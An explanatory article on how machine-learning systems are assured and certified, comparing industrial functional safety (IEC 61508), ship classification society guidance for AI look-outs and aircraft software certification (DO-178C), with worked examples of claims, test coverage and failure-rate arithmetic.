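# AI assurance in practice: how machine-learning systems are evaluated, and how this compares with safety certification

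## What assurance is and how safety-critical equipment is certified

AI assurance means gathering evidence about a machine-learning system, and arguing from it, so that people can decide whether to rely on the system for a stated use. Developers do part of this work on their own products, and customers, test laboratories, regulators and specialist companies do the rest. The systems include cameras that keep a look-out on ships, medical software, driverless taxis and the large language models behind chatbots. Many are part of products that need a safety certificate. Certification of aircraft, ships and machinery was developed for equipment whose engineers wrote down beforehand what it should do. Most of the difficulties of AI assurance arise because a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead.

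People use the word "assurance" loosely. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, published by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), lists impact assessments, bias audits, certification and mathematical proof as assurance techniques. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the vocabulary for this field in the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 series. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance is therefore always about a particular claim. ISO requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement that a defined property stays within limits, under stated conditions and for a stated time, with a limit on the uncertainty, so a general statement such as "the machine is safe" does not qualify.

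The *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to the main industrial safety standard, describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, a circuit cuts the motor's power and applies a brake. One claim about this machine might be that, during routine cleaning, an operator who lifts the cover cannot touch the blade while it turns. Suppose the evidence is a record of 500 timed openings in which the blade never took longer than 0.7 seconds to stop. These timings support the claim only if an argument connects the two. The argument could be that the brake in the trials was as worn as the maintenance rules allow, and that a hand needs at least one second to get from the edge of the cover to the blade, so the blade stops before the hand reaches it.

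An assurance case is an auditable document that presents a claim, the argument for it and the supporting evidence. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. The argument must be sound, which in ISO's usage means that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. If some operators can reach the blade in half a second, the conclusion of the argument above still follows from its premises, but one of those premises is false, and timing the brake another 500 times would not fix that.

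Verification checks that a product as built meets its specification. If the specification allows one second for the blade to stop, verification means timing the blade. Validation checks that the specification meets real needs, such as whether one second is short enough to protect the people who clean the machine. Certifiers use the words slightly differently. In ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), verification confirms a claim about something that has already happened, and validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

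### Who checks and who attests

Conformity assessment is any demonstration that a product, process, person or organisation fulfils stated requirements. Testing is one form of it, in which a laboratory follows a procedure to determine a characteristic, such as a stopping time of 0.7 seconds. Certification is a formal statement, made after a review and a decision, that the requirements have been met. A test report can support certification, but it is not a certificate. Accreditation is official recognition that a laboratory or certification body is competent to do its work.

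Assessments are also classified by who does them. A first-party assessment is done by the maker, or by an outside consultant the maker hires and controls. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, typically a buyer. ISO also puts regulators who protect consumers in this group, which everyday use of the term "third-party" tends to ignore. A third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Only a third party can certify a product, and a maker's attestation to its own product is called a declaration.

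### One software requirement, from hazard to certificate

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. The edition in force dates from 2010. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is the draft of a third edition and sets out a sequence from first concept to disposal. Suppose the maker of the blade machine replaces the interlock circuit with a small programmable controller, so that software now has to stop the blade.

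The sequence opens with a hazard analysis. Engineers list what could hurt someone (here, a hand on a moving blade during cleaning) and how it could come about, deliberate tampering included. They then estimate the risk from the severity of the injury, the time people spend near the blade, their chance of avoiding it and the likelihood of the event. The result is a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. As the software company itemis stresses in its glossary, the level belongs to the individual safety function and not to the machine as a whole. Each level corresponds to a band of tolerable failure rates:

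| SIL | Rarely needed function: average probability of failure when needed | Frequently or continuously needed function: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
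| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Operators clean the blade daily, so the hourly column applies. Say the analysis gives SIL 2. (Aviation grades its software on a scale of its own.)

Next, the engineers write the requirement down and number it. SR-12 might read, "When the cover sensor reports an opening of more than 5 millimetres, the controller shall cut motor power and apply the brake within 0.05 seconds." This step is hard to do correctly. *SISTEMA cookbook 6*, from DGUV, the German social accident insurers, reports that after almost two decades of practice, incomplete, incorrect or misleading definitions of safety functions still appear, even in generic safety standards.

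A programmer then writes the code for SR-12 and records which lines implement it, and a tester writes tests that refer to the same number. DGUV's *Safety-related application software for machinery* explains that European machinery standards prescribe this pairing through the V-model. Specification, design and code run down one arm of the V, and a test for each stage runs up the other. The purpose is to prevent systematic errors, which are mistakes that cause the same failure whenever the same conditions return. Because software does not wear out as a brake does, its SIL is mainly a grade of how rigorously it was developed. Bohlscheid (2025) lists modular programming, documented specifications and functional tests as basic measures for machine software, and extended tests, programming guidelines and configuration management (control over which version of everything is in use) as additional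 ones.

Someone other than the programmer has to review all this, and the IEC draft sets minimum degrees of independence for verification, validation, audit and assessment. The 61508 Association's *CASS-508-SW* (2023), a checklist for assessors of safety software, gives an idea of where the effort goes. Of its 45 items, 18 concern design and development, seven verification, four the requirements specification and four later modifications. Only two concern validating the finished system, with four more on planning for it. If the assessor is satisfied, a certificate may be issued by an independent body, such as one of the German TÜV organisations, rather than by the IEC. Gofore (2025) notes that people often mean TÜV assessments of such components when they say "safety certification".

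The certificate covers the version that the assessor examined. If the maker wants to raise the threshold from 5 to 10 millimetres because customers complain of needless stops, engineers must work out which requirements, code and tests the change affects, redo the relevant steps and keep a record.

Running a machine and counting its failures would take too long to show that it is safe enough to sell. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which drops to 5% when λt is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2, the maker would need about 3 million hours, or 340 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. A thousand machines could accumulate those hours in four months, but they would already have been sold to customers. Confidence before sale therefore has to come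 largely from how the engineers built the product: the written requirement, the traceable code and the independent review.

### What a machine-learning model is

Suppose the maker now replaces the cover with a camera above the blade and software that must stop the motor whenever a hand comes near. No programmer can list every pattern of pixels a hand could produce, so the maker trains a model.

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. This one takes the pixels of an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a hand, and the controller stops the blade when the score passes a threshold. To train it, engineers collect images, label each one "hand" or "no hand", and choose a loss function ℓ, which measures how far a score lies from the correct label. Write f_θ(x) for the score that the model gives image x with parameters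 θ. Training is a search for values of θ that make the average loss over the n training images,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

small, where yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ. An algorithm nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this a great many times. At no point does anyone write a rule about fingers.

A model with a low training loss can still fail on new images, because it may have fitted the peculiarities of the images it was trained on. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, call good performance on unseen inputs, or generalisation, the central challenge of verifying a model. Engineers therefore keep some data out of training. They use one share to compare versions of the model and tune the training algorithm's settings, a step they call "validation". Ashmore and colleagues point out that validation means something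 different in software engineering, where independent assessors establish whether a system satisfies its users' needs. Engineers use a further data set, assembled separately from the training data, for the final test.

If the model finds the hand in all of 10,000 test images that contain one, the arithmetic above gives 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This holds only if the images are independent and come from the same mix of situations that will occur in the workshop, and the second condition is harder to meet.

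Engineers limit the conditions that a claim covers by stating an operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the camera, these might be indoor light above a certain brightness, a clean lens, and hands either bare or in work gloves. The claim does not cover performance outside the ODD. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, includes a similar limit in its definition of assurance, which covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope".

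Distribution shift, or drift, is a difference between the data engineers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. A new brand of glove or an ageing sensor can cause it. It can also happen within the ODD. If a model misses 1 in 1,000 bare hands and 1 in 50 gloved ones, and gloves appear in 5% of the test images, its overall test miss rate is about 0.2%. If the workshop then makes gloves compulsory and 80% of hands wear them, the rate rises to about 1.6%, eight times as high, even though every image still meets the stated conditions.

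### What learning does to certification

The certificate for the cover switch rested on three assumptions, and the camera disturbs each of them.

Certification assumes that engineers specify behaviour in advance. SR-12, for example, defines what the controller must do for every reading of the cover sensor. A requirement like "Stop the blade when a hand is near" leaves open what the software must do for some images, and in practice the training images supply the missing detail. If nobody photographed a hand holding a cleaning rag, the specification has a gap that reviewers can't find by reading the requirements document.

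It also assumes that an assessor can trace the design to the requirements. An assessor can inspect the lines of code for SR-12, but no one can point to the parameters that deal with gloves, because every training image helped to shape all of them. Kapusta and colleagues add that small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and they contrast this with deterministic software, which engineers can test exhaustively. The contrast seems overstated, because a trained model with fixed parameters is usually deterministic too, and nobody tests a large conventional program on every input. Losing the ability to read the design and reason about untested inputs is more serious. Mathematical proof can restore some of that ability where engineers can state a property formally, but "hand" has no formal definition.

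Finally, certification assumes that the product will not change afterwards. Retraining on new images can alter all the parameters at once, so engineers cannot confine the change to one module and retest only that. Even an unaltered model can perform worse as its operating conditions change. Kapusta and colleagues conclude that a declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it. The Norwegian assurance company DNV likewise contrasts fixed-term approvals, lasting five years for example, with the continuous validation that AI-enabled systems need. The older vocabulary is of limited help here because ISO's 2025 standard expressly excludes the assurance of services in ongoing operation.

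The next edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027 according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page, will address part of the problem. The draft sorts AI software into three technology classes, roughly by how well existing safety methods fit it. According to the British standards body BSI, the draft applies to class I as it stands and to class II only with extra requirements from a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows the use of SILs for the hardware that runs such software.

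Assurance providers have meanwhile developed evaluations specific to machine learning, which DNV's *PRAISE* project groups under four heads:

- Data coverage evaluation checks whether the training, test and operational data are relevant, complete and balanced for the intended use.
- Integrity evaluation checks, by validation, verification and testing, that the model does what its users require of it.
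- Adversarial testing pits the model against someone who is trying to mislead it, corrupt it, copy it or extract data from it.
- Continuous assurance keeps the evidence for a system valid while the system and its surroundings change.

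## How ship classification societies assess machine learning

DNV is a classification society, an organisation that writes technical rules for ships, checks designs against them and sends surveyors on board to see whether ships still comply. Governments also rely on these societies. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, the state whose flag a ship flies must ensure that it meets minimum standards. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* that many flag states have appointed independent bodies to inspect and verify ships for them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits the societies' construction rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the rules of all twelve members of the International Association of Classification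 Societies (IACS) conformed at the latest audit.

Navigation equipment also needs type approval. For integrated navigation systems, an international standard prescribes the tests and the expected results. No such standard covers AI in navigation equipment yet. The IMO was asked to develop one in a 2026 submission, which the Council of the EU published.

### Why a look-out is hard to assess

An AI look-out consists of cameras and a model that finds and identifies objects on the water. DNV's *AI on Watch* illustrates the task. For a student competition in March 2025, DNV supplied 464 labelled images from a camera on a Hurtigruten ship, with ten classes of object. Two of the classes were for sailing boats, because the collision regulations call for different behaviour towards a sailing boat depending on whether it is under sail or under engine. A yacht using its engine counts as a motor vessel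 even if its sails are up, and a human look-out can easily miss this at a distance.

Vasanthan and colleagues at DNV describe the problem from the tester's side. The number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of parameters that define one. Some situations will occur within months of operation and others once in a hundred years. The collision regulations use terms such as "ample time" and "good seamanship", which are deliberately flexible and hard to turn into pass/fail criteria. A long-standing principle also requires an unconventional design to be at least as safe as a conventional one, but human performance on the bridge is difficult to measure, so nobody can say precisely what level of performance the camera has to match.

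### DNV's four evaluations and the PRAISE tools

DNV assesses machine learning with the four evaluations at the end of the previous section. In a data coverage evaluation of a look-out system, for example, an assessor might ask whether the images were taken from the height of a ship's bridge (relevance), whether any show a small boat in fog at night (completeness) and whether ferries outnumber kayaks a hundred to one (balance).

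DNV's services page *Artificial Intelligence* names four threats for adversarial testing. Evasion means altering what the camera sees so that the model misreads it. Poisoning means corrupting the training data, extraction means copying the model by querying it, and inference means working out facts about the training data from the model's outputs.

DNV's PRAISE project (the name stands for Product Assurance of AI-enabled Systems) is building tools for this work, and DNV names three:

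- Data Representativeness Testing checks whether a data set represents the critical scenarios. Engineers can use it before they have trained any model, when a gap is still cheap to fill.
- Image Perturbation Testing degrades images in common ways, at several levels of severity, and measures how well the model copes.
- Model-based Active Testing uses a scoring strategy for cases in which the estimated uncertainty is high. DNV says little more about it, but the purpose is presumably to spend test effort on the inputs about which the model is least sure.

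DNV describes the tools but gives no results from them. It says it wants tools to bring its AI assurance "to a level that matches our traditional assurance services", which implies that its AI assurance does not yet match them.

### Arguing that a ship can navigate safely in fog

Someone has to decide what the evidence from a test tool is meant to show. DNV's procedure for this is *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), a 73-page recommended practice usually cited by its number, DNV-RP-0671. In a DNV presentation, *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, Hafver (2025) stresses that the practice sets requirements for the assurance process. Whoever follows the process then works out the requirements for the AI itself. DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article about keeping such evidence current, lists four steps and gives the example claim "The ship can navigate safely in fog."

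**Define the assurance basis.** The team describes the system, finds out what the people affected by it care about and turns this into initial claims. As it stands, the fog claim would not satisfy the ISO definition of a claim, because it sets no limits. A usable version might say that, in visibility down to 500 metres and at no more than 8 knots, the ship keeps at least 200 metres from every other vessel, and would add how certain this has to be. (These figures are only illustrative.)

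**Plan assurance activities.** The team decides how to support the claim and where to concentrate its effort. DNV splits the example claim into two sub-claims: that the vision model handles reduced visibility, and that the software steering the ship still works reliably in those conditions.

**Substantiate claims.** DNV lists test results, simulation, robustness checks, monitoring logs and risk analysis as evidence, but doesn't say which sub-claims each should support. For the vision model, the obvious evidence is detection rates at each distance on labelled images from real fog, plus a robustness check with artificial fog of increasing density. Detection rates are the right evidence if "handles" means that the model still finds boats. If it means that the model warns when it can no longer detect them, so that radar can take over, the team needs to measure how reliably it gives that warning.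 For the navigation system, the team would simulate encounters in which detections are late, misplaced or missing.

Even good evidence for both sub-claims would not be enough, because they depend on each other. Suppose the model finds a small boat at 1,500 metres in clear air and at 400 metres in fog, and the ship needs 600 metres to stop. The model may perform as well as any camera could, and the navigation software may respond perfectly to every detection, but in fog the ship will still hit the boat unless something makes it slow down. DNV's practice therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the crew and the surroundings. The safety argument needs a hazard analysis and trials of the complete ship as well as tests of its parts.

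**Evaluate risks.** The team judges whether its confidence is justified and, if not, changes the system, for example by lowering the speed limit or forbidding autonomous operation in fog. The team repeats the steps after retraining, a new camera or a call at an unfamiliar port.

### Assurance modules and contracts

Different companies usually supply the cameras, the planning software and the thrusters, and none of them can assure the whole ship. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) divide the assurance case into modules, one for each component, and connect them by contracts. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions about everything outside the component and G is what the component guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. Further modules show that each assumption follows from what another part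 of the system guarantees or assumes.

Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, tried this on collision avoidance for an autonomous passenger ferry. They asked how the motion planner could give an unsafe order (no order at all, or a wrong speed, position or heading) and what could cause it to do so. Causes outside the planner became assumptions in its contract, with matching guarantees elsewhere:

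| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness (sensors and their processing) | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant for the location | Data on obstacles and on the ferry itself, within an agreed accuracy |
| Motion planner | A valid route and safety distance; all obstacle data and all data on the ferry, within the agreed accuracy; a positioning system that moves the ferry as ordered | The next order that keeps the ferry safe, allowing for those inaccuracies |
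| Positioning system | It receives an order | It moves the ferry accordingly, within an agreed accuracy |
| Person or system responsible for the ferry | (none stated) | A valid route and safety distance |

Suppose the planner assumes that obstacle positions are accurate to within 10 metres, and the cameras guarantee 6. If the owner fits cheaper cameras that guarantee 8, the planner's module stays valid, and only the camera module and its link to the planner need new work. If fog pushes the error to 15 metres, the assumption fails and the planner's guarantee no longer holds. According to McGeorge and Glomsrud, reusing modules whose assumptions have not changed saves the most work.

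The saving depends on the contracts being complete, which the theory cannot ensure. McGeorge and Glomsrud say that experts in each field must judge whether they are. The ferry example has a gap. The planner assumes that it receives *all* obstacle data, but the situational-awareness contract guarantees obstacle data without the word "all". Glomsrud and colleagues may take the word as implied, but detecting every obstacle is the hardest part of the guarantee for a trained detector to meet. If the model misses a kayak, the planner receives no position for it, so there is no position error to compare with the agreed accuracy.

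Glomsrud and colleagues also sort evidence into observations of how a component behaves, insight into how it works inside, and circumstantial evidence about the developer's competence. The certificate for the blade controller in the previous section rested largely on insight, since an assessor could read the code. Assessing a trained detector relies more on observation. The team considers real ferry trips insufficient on their own and adds simulation. They use the contract to plan the simulations. Its assumptions show which conditions to vary and how accurate the simulator must be, and its guarantee provides the measure of success, such as the distance kept. They leave the details to further research and give no figures for the agreed accuracies.

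### Bureau Veritas's guidance note

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a guidance note with the number NI692, is more concrete. The French society published it in October 2025 and asks for 18 documents:

- four describe the operation: its context, the functions that rely on the model, the degree of human oversight, and roles;
- five deal with risk: a risk assessment, protective measures, bias, effects on people and society, and a plan for reassessment;
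- two cover the collection and preparation of data;
- two cover the model's design and evaluation;
- three cover validation of the complete system, its technical environment and its installation;
- two cover monitoring and maintenance.

The developer evaluates the model, and the system's operator validates it on real-world data. Bureau Veritas reviews their reports, and the note describes no tests by the society itself. In the previous section's terms, the first and second parties do the testing and a third party reviews it.

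Such a review can still catch many problems. The note's worked example is a ship that navigates autonomously under human supervision. The applicant says the system works by day and by night, but according to the data sheet for its 50,000 training images, most were taken in daylight. A reviewer can see the problem by comparing the applicant's claim with the data sheet, without running the model.

The example ODD for the same ship requires:

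- visibility greater than 2 nautical miles;
- no extreme weather within 200 nautical miles;
- at least 90% data coverage from all sensors;
- a live connection to support staff on shore;
- currents within "predictable ranges", for which the example gives no figure.

Two nautical miles is 3.7 kilometres, and meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 kilometre, so this ship would leave its ODD well before conditions counted as fog. But the example also lists fog, except heavy fog, among the conditions in which the system can operate. Both can be true if fog puts the ship into what Bureau Veritas calls a degraded state, in which the system switches to a simplified model and the ship slows down. DNV's fog claim would then be about this ship's degraded state, and tests in clear weather would provide little evidence for or against it.

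Bureau Veritas grades automation and human oversight separately:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A0 | People operate the ship's function; the model takes no action |
| A1 | The model gives analyses or recommendations only |
| A2 | The model acts once an operator has explicitly approved |
| A3 | The model acts without approval and always informs the operator |
| A4 | The model acts without approval and informs the operator only in an emergency |
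| H1 | A person initiates every action |
| H2 | The system initiates actions; a person monitors and can intervene at once |
| H3 | Nobody monitors, but a person can intervene at once when alerted |
| H4 | A person intervenes only after an incident |

A look-out system that only warns the officer on watch is A1. Elsewhere the note says operators should be able to halt or override a system at any time, which is hard to reconcile with H4.

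The applicant proposes and justifies the acceptance criteria, and Bureau Veritas may question or reject them. As examples, the note's sample evaluation report requires an accuracy of at least 0.90, with 0.85 on deliberately disturbed images and 0.80 on images unlike the training data. The closest the note comes to setting a minimum is a remark that a maximum error rate of 0.3 may be considered insufficient. The sample report also shows that a pass can depend on whether a criterion applies to the average or the lowest score. The model averages 0.88 on disturbed images, which the report describes as strong robustness, but its lowest score is 0.83, so it would fail if the 0.85 threshold applied to the lowest score.

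A look-out model's accuracy per image is a poor guide to its chance of missing a ship altogether, which is what the failure rates in conventional certification refer to. A camera takes many images of an approaching ship. If a model with 90% accuracy missed the ship in one image out of ten, independently each time, it would miss it in five consecutive images only once in 100,000 cases. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because a fog bank or a low sun affects all five images.

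Bureau Veritas may require a new assessment of risk, bias and impact when the sensitivity of the data, the complexity of the system, the regulations or the operating environment change, or when performance drops significantly. The operator also sets a regular interval for reassessment. A new *approval* is necessary only when a change affects the operational context, which includes the ODD. The note's sample maintenance report describes a detector retrained to find small vessels at night and in moderate fog. The operator must document new evaluation and validation results for it, but if the ODD stays the same, the note does not require a new approval, even though retraining may have changed every parameter. This looks lenient compared with the treatment of the blade controller, where even a new threshold led to new checks.

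The Bureau Veritas note excludes language models, rule-based AI and uses that the EU's AI Act prohibits, and refers cybersecurity to a separate set of rules. It also excludes the integration of machine-learning systems as components of larger systems. This last exclusion is serious for a look-out, which is nearly always part of a larger system. The note calls for a test of compatibility with the surrounding system, but it largely leaves out the dependence between detection distance and stopping distance in the fog example. DNV's contracts are meant to address that kind of problem.

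### Lloyd's Register's trial of the Orca AI look-out

Lloyd's Register, the British society, has assessed a commercial AI look-out system at sea. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* describes the product, the Orca AI SeaPod, as a sensor head with day and thermal cameras and a field of view of up to 360 degrees, mounted on top of the bridge. It identifies objects, estimates their distance and shows them on a console, so it would count as A1 on Bureau Veritas's scale. The trial took place on a small container ship that sailed 828 nautical miles from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta by way of Bar in Montenegro. The route included the Strait of Messina, crowded port approaches and open water. Han Beng Koe, a ship performance specialist at Lloyd's Register, was on board as assessor. Lloyd's Register compared the system with established navigation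 references, measured its precision and recall, and asked the crew how usable it was.

Precision is the share of the system's detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the system detects. Suppose a ship passes 40 boats and buoys, and its look-out system raises 50 alerts, of which 36 are for different real objects and 14 are for waves or reflections. Its recall is 36 out of 40, or 90%, and its precision is 36 out of 50, or 72%. If engineers lower the alert threshold, the system might find 39 of the 40 objects but raise 80 alerts, so recall would rise to 97.5% and precision would fall to 49%. The DNV team behind the student competition told participants to put recall first, because a ship can hit an object that the system misses. Precision still matters, because officers on the bridge may start ignoring alerts if half of them are false, and asking the crew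 is one way to find out whether they do.

Computer Weekly's report gives no figures for precision, recall or the crew's feedback, so a shipowner can't tell from it how often the system misses a fishing boat. It quotes Koe's view that the trial gave "a clear indication of the performance potential" of the technology, and a statement by Orca AI's co-founder that more than 1,200 vessels use the product.

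Any figures would also need careful reading, because the assessor can calculate recall only by knowing which objects the system missed. That information has to come from radar, ships' identification signals or people on the bridge. The SeaPod is designed to find small, close objects that traditional systems do not always show. If the camera and every reference miss the same kayak, it does not enter the calculation, and recall comes out too high. The voyage was also short, because 828 nautical miles take only about 55 hours at 15 knots. By the arithmetic of the previous section, even 55 hours without a dangerous miss would show with 95% confidence only that such misses happen less often than about once every 18 hours. A trial of this length can reveal bad performance and awkward design, but it cannot establish that serious failures are rare.

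### The class certificate and the law in late 2026

Class certification relies on ships changing slowly. Steel corrodes and engines wear over years, and surveyors check them at fixed intervals. DNV (2023) says that its conventional certificates normally last three to five years, but that each new data point could invalidate the certificate of an AI-enabled system. Taken literally, the second claim applies only to models that keep learning in service. A new image doesn't change a model with fixed parameters, but it may show that the sea no longer looks like the training data, which would weaken the grounds for the certificate.

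The IMO's new code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, keeps the traditional survey cycle and adds to it. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), which contains the text, provides for initial, annual, intermediate and renewal surveys. An additional survey should follow major modifications, including software updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of any software system. Whether this covers a retrained detector is a matter of judgement, since the detector could be compatible, secure and stable but worse at detecting kayaks. The code lists a missed survey, a missed endorsement and a change of flag as grounds for a certificate to lapse, but not a change of model.

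In IACS's *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), the classification societies proposed that the record accompanying the certificate should list the certified software version and the version at which a new survey is due. Certificates for industrial software already work this way.

None of these documents is binding in itself. DNV-RP-0671 is a recommended practice and NI692 is a guidance note, so they bind an owner only if a contract, a flag state or an insurer requires them. The MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is non-mandatory and applies only to cargo ships, so it does not cover passenger vessels such as the autonomous ferry. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the latest date for adopting a mandatory version, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. According to DNV's summary of the session, 2032 is the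 earliest possible date for entry into force, and the committee may have to revisit the timetable.

According to the same summary, the code applies to single autonomous functions even when a crew on board handles the rest. A camera look-out that only informs the officer seems to fall outside the code, because the IMO counts technology as autonomous when it controls actions without human intervention. If the owner connects the same camera to the steering, the code applies. The owner must then agree evaluation criteria with the flag state, which the code bases on the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship".

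## What aircraft certification demands of machine learning

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on failures, whereas shipping regulators have not set a figure for how reliably an AI look-out must detect other vessels. For large passenger aircraft, the limit for failures that could destroy the aircraft is one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). No practical test programme could show that software meets this limit, so certification of airborne software relies on evidence of how engineers wrote and checked it. Much of that evidence does not exist for a trained model.

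### Software levels A to E

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each aircraft function could fail and grade each failure by its worst credible effect. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the grade leads to two requirements. A quantitative safety objective limits how often the failure may occur on average, and a development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous the development must be. Hardware has to meet both, but software receives only a DAL because the aviation guidelines deliberately assign it no failure probability.

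The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. The limits in the third column are for large aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives checked independently | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
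| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major: significantly smaller safety margins or higher crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller margins or higher workload | 10⁻³ | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the source code complies with the detailed design. The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C. At level D, the checks mainly cover the high-level requirements and the tests against them. From level C upwards, engineers must also verify the detailed design and the code. Levels B and A add few objectives, but they require someone other than the author to do many more of the checks. The aviation authority, or company employees acting on its behalf, then reviews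 the evidence. This use of company employees was questioned after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

### Traceability and structural coverage

Under DO-178C, software must be traceable in the same way as the blade controller's software, but through more steps. Engineers derive high-level software requirements from the system requirements, low-level requirements from those, and source code from the low-level requirements. Assessors also trace the links backwards to find code with no requirement behind it, which may do something that nobody intended.

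Engineers also write the tests from the requirements. Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. Suppose a controller raises the ground spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce lift after landing, when this expression is true:

(weight on wheels AND wheels turning) OR pilot override

A single test in which the spoilers go up runs the statement that raises them, which is enough for level C. For level B the decision must also come out both ways, so the engineers need a second test. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests achieve this:

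| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels turning | Override | Spoilers go up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the override differs between tests 3 and 4, so it must have caused the change. If the tests written from the requirements include nothing like test 4, the engineers have found a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

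A neural network can reach 100% code coverage with one test. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A programmer can write this as a short loop over all the neurons. Any image, even a photograph of a cat, will execute every line. Apart from the checks that end the loops, the only decision is the comparison with zero. Among thousands of neurons, some sums will be positive and others negative, so the same image covers both outcomes. The decision has only one condition, so the network meets even the level A criterion. The coverage figure is correct but nearly worthless, because a detector of runway signs differs from a detector of faces in its weights, which coverage tools treat as data.

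Pei, Cao and colleagues tried to repair the measure in *DeepXplore* (2017) by proposing neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the idea in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) and found that test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects. Neurons have no requirements attached to them, so activating one doesn't show that the network does what it should.

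### How much testing a failure rate needs

If reading the design is no longer possible, engineers might hope to test the model for long enough instead. The calculation for the blade controller also works for separate trials. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and 95% confidence requires:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

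The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Counting each flight hour as a trial gives these totals:

| Level | Limit per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

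One failure during the tests raises the total to about 4.7/p. If the engineers then correct the software, they have a new product and, strictly speaking, must start counting again.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, worked through this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of such software, even for fault-tolerant designs. In one such design, separate teams write several versions of a program and the aircraft uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail independently on one flight in 100,000, both will fail on only one flight in 10 billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and checking whether the failures are independent would take as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly. The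 same objection applies to two neural networks trained on similar images.

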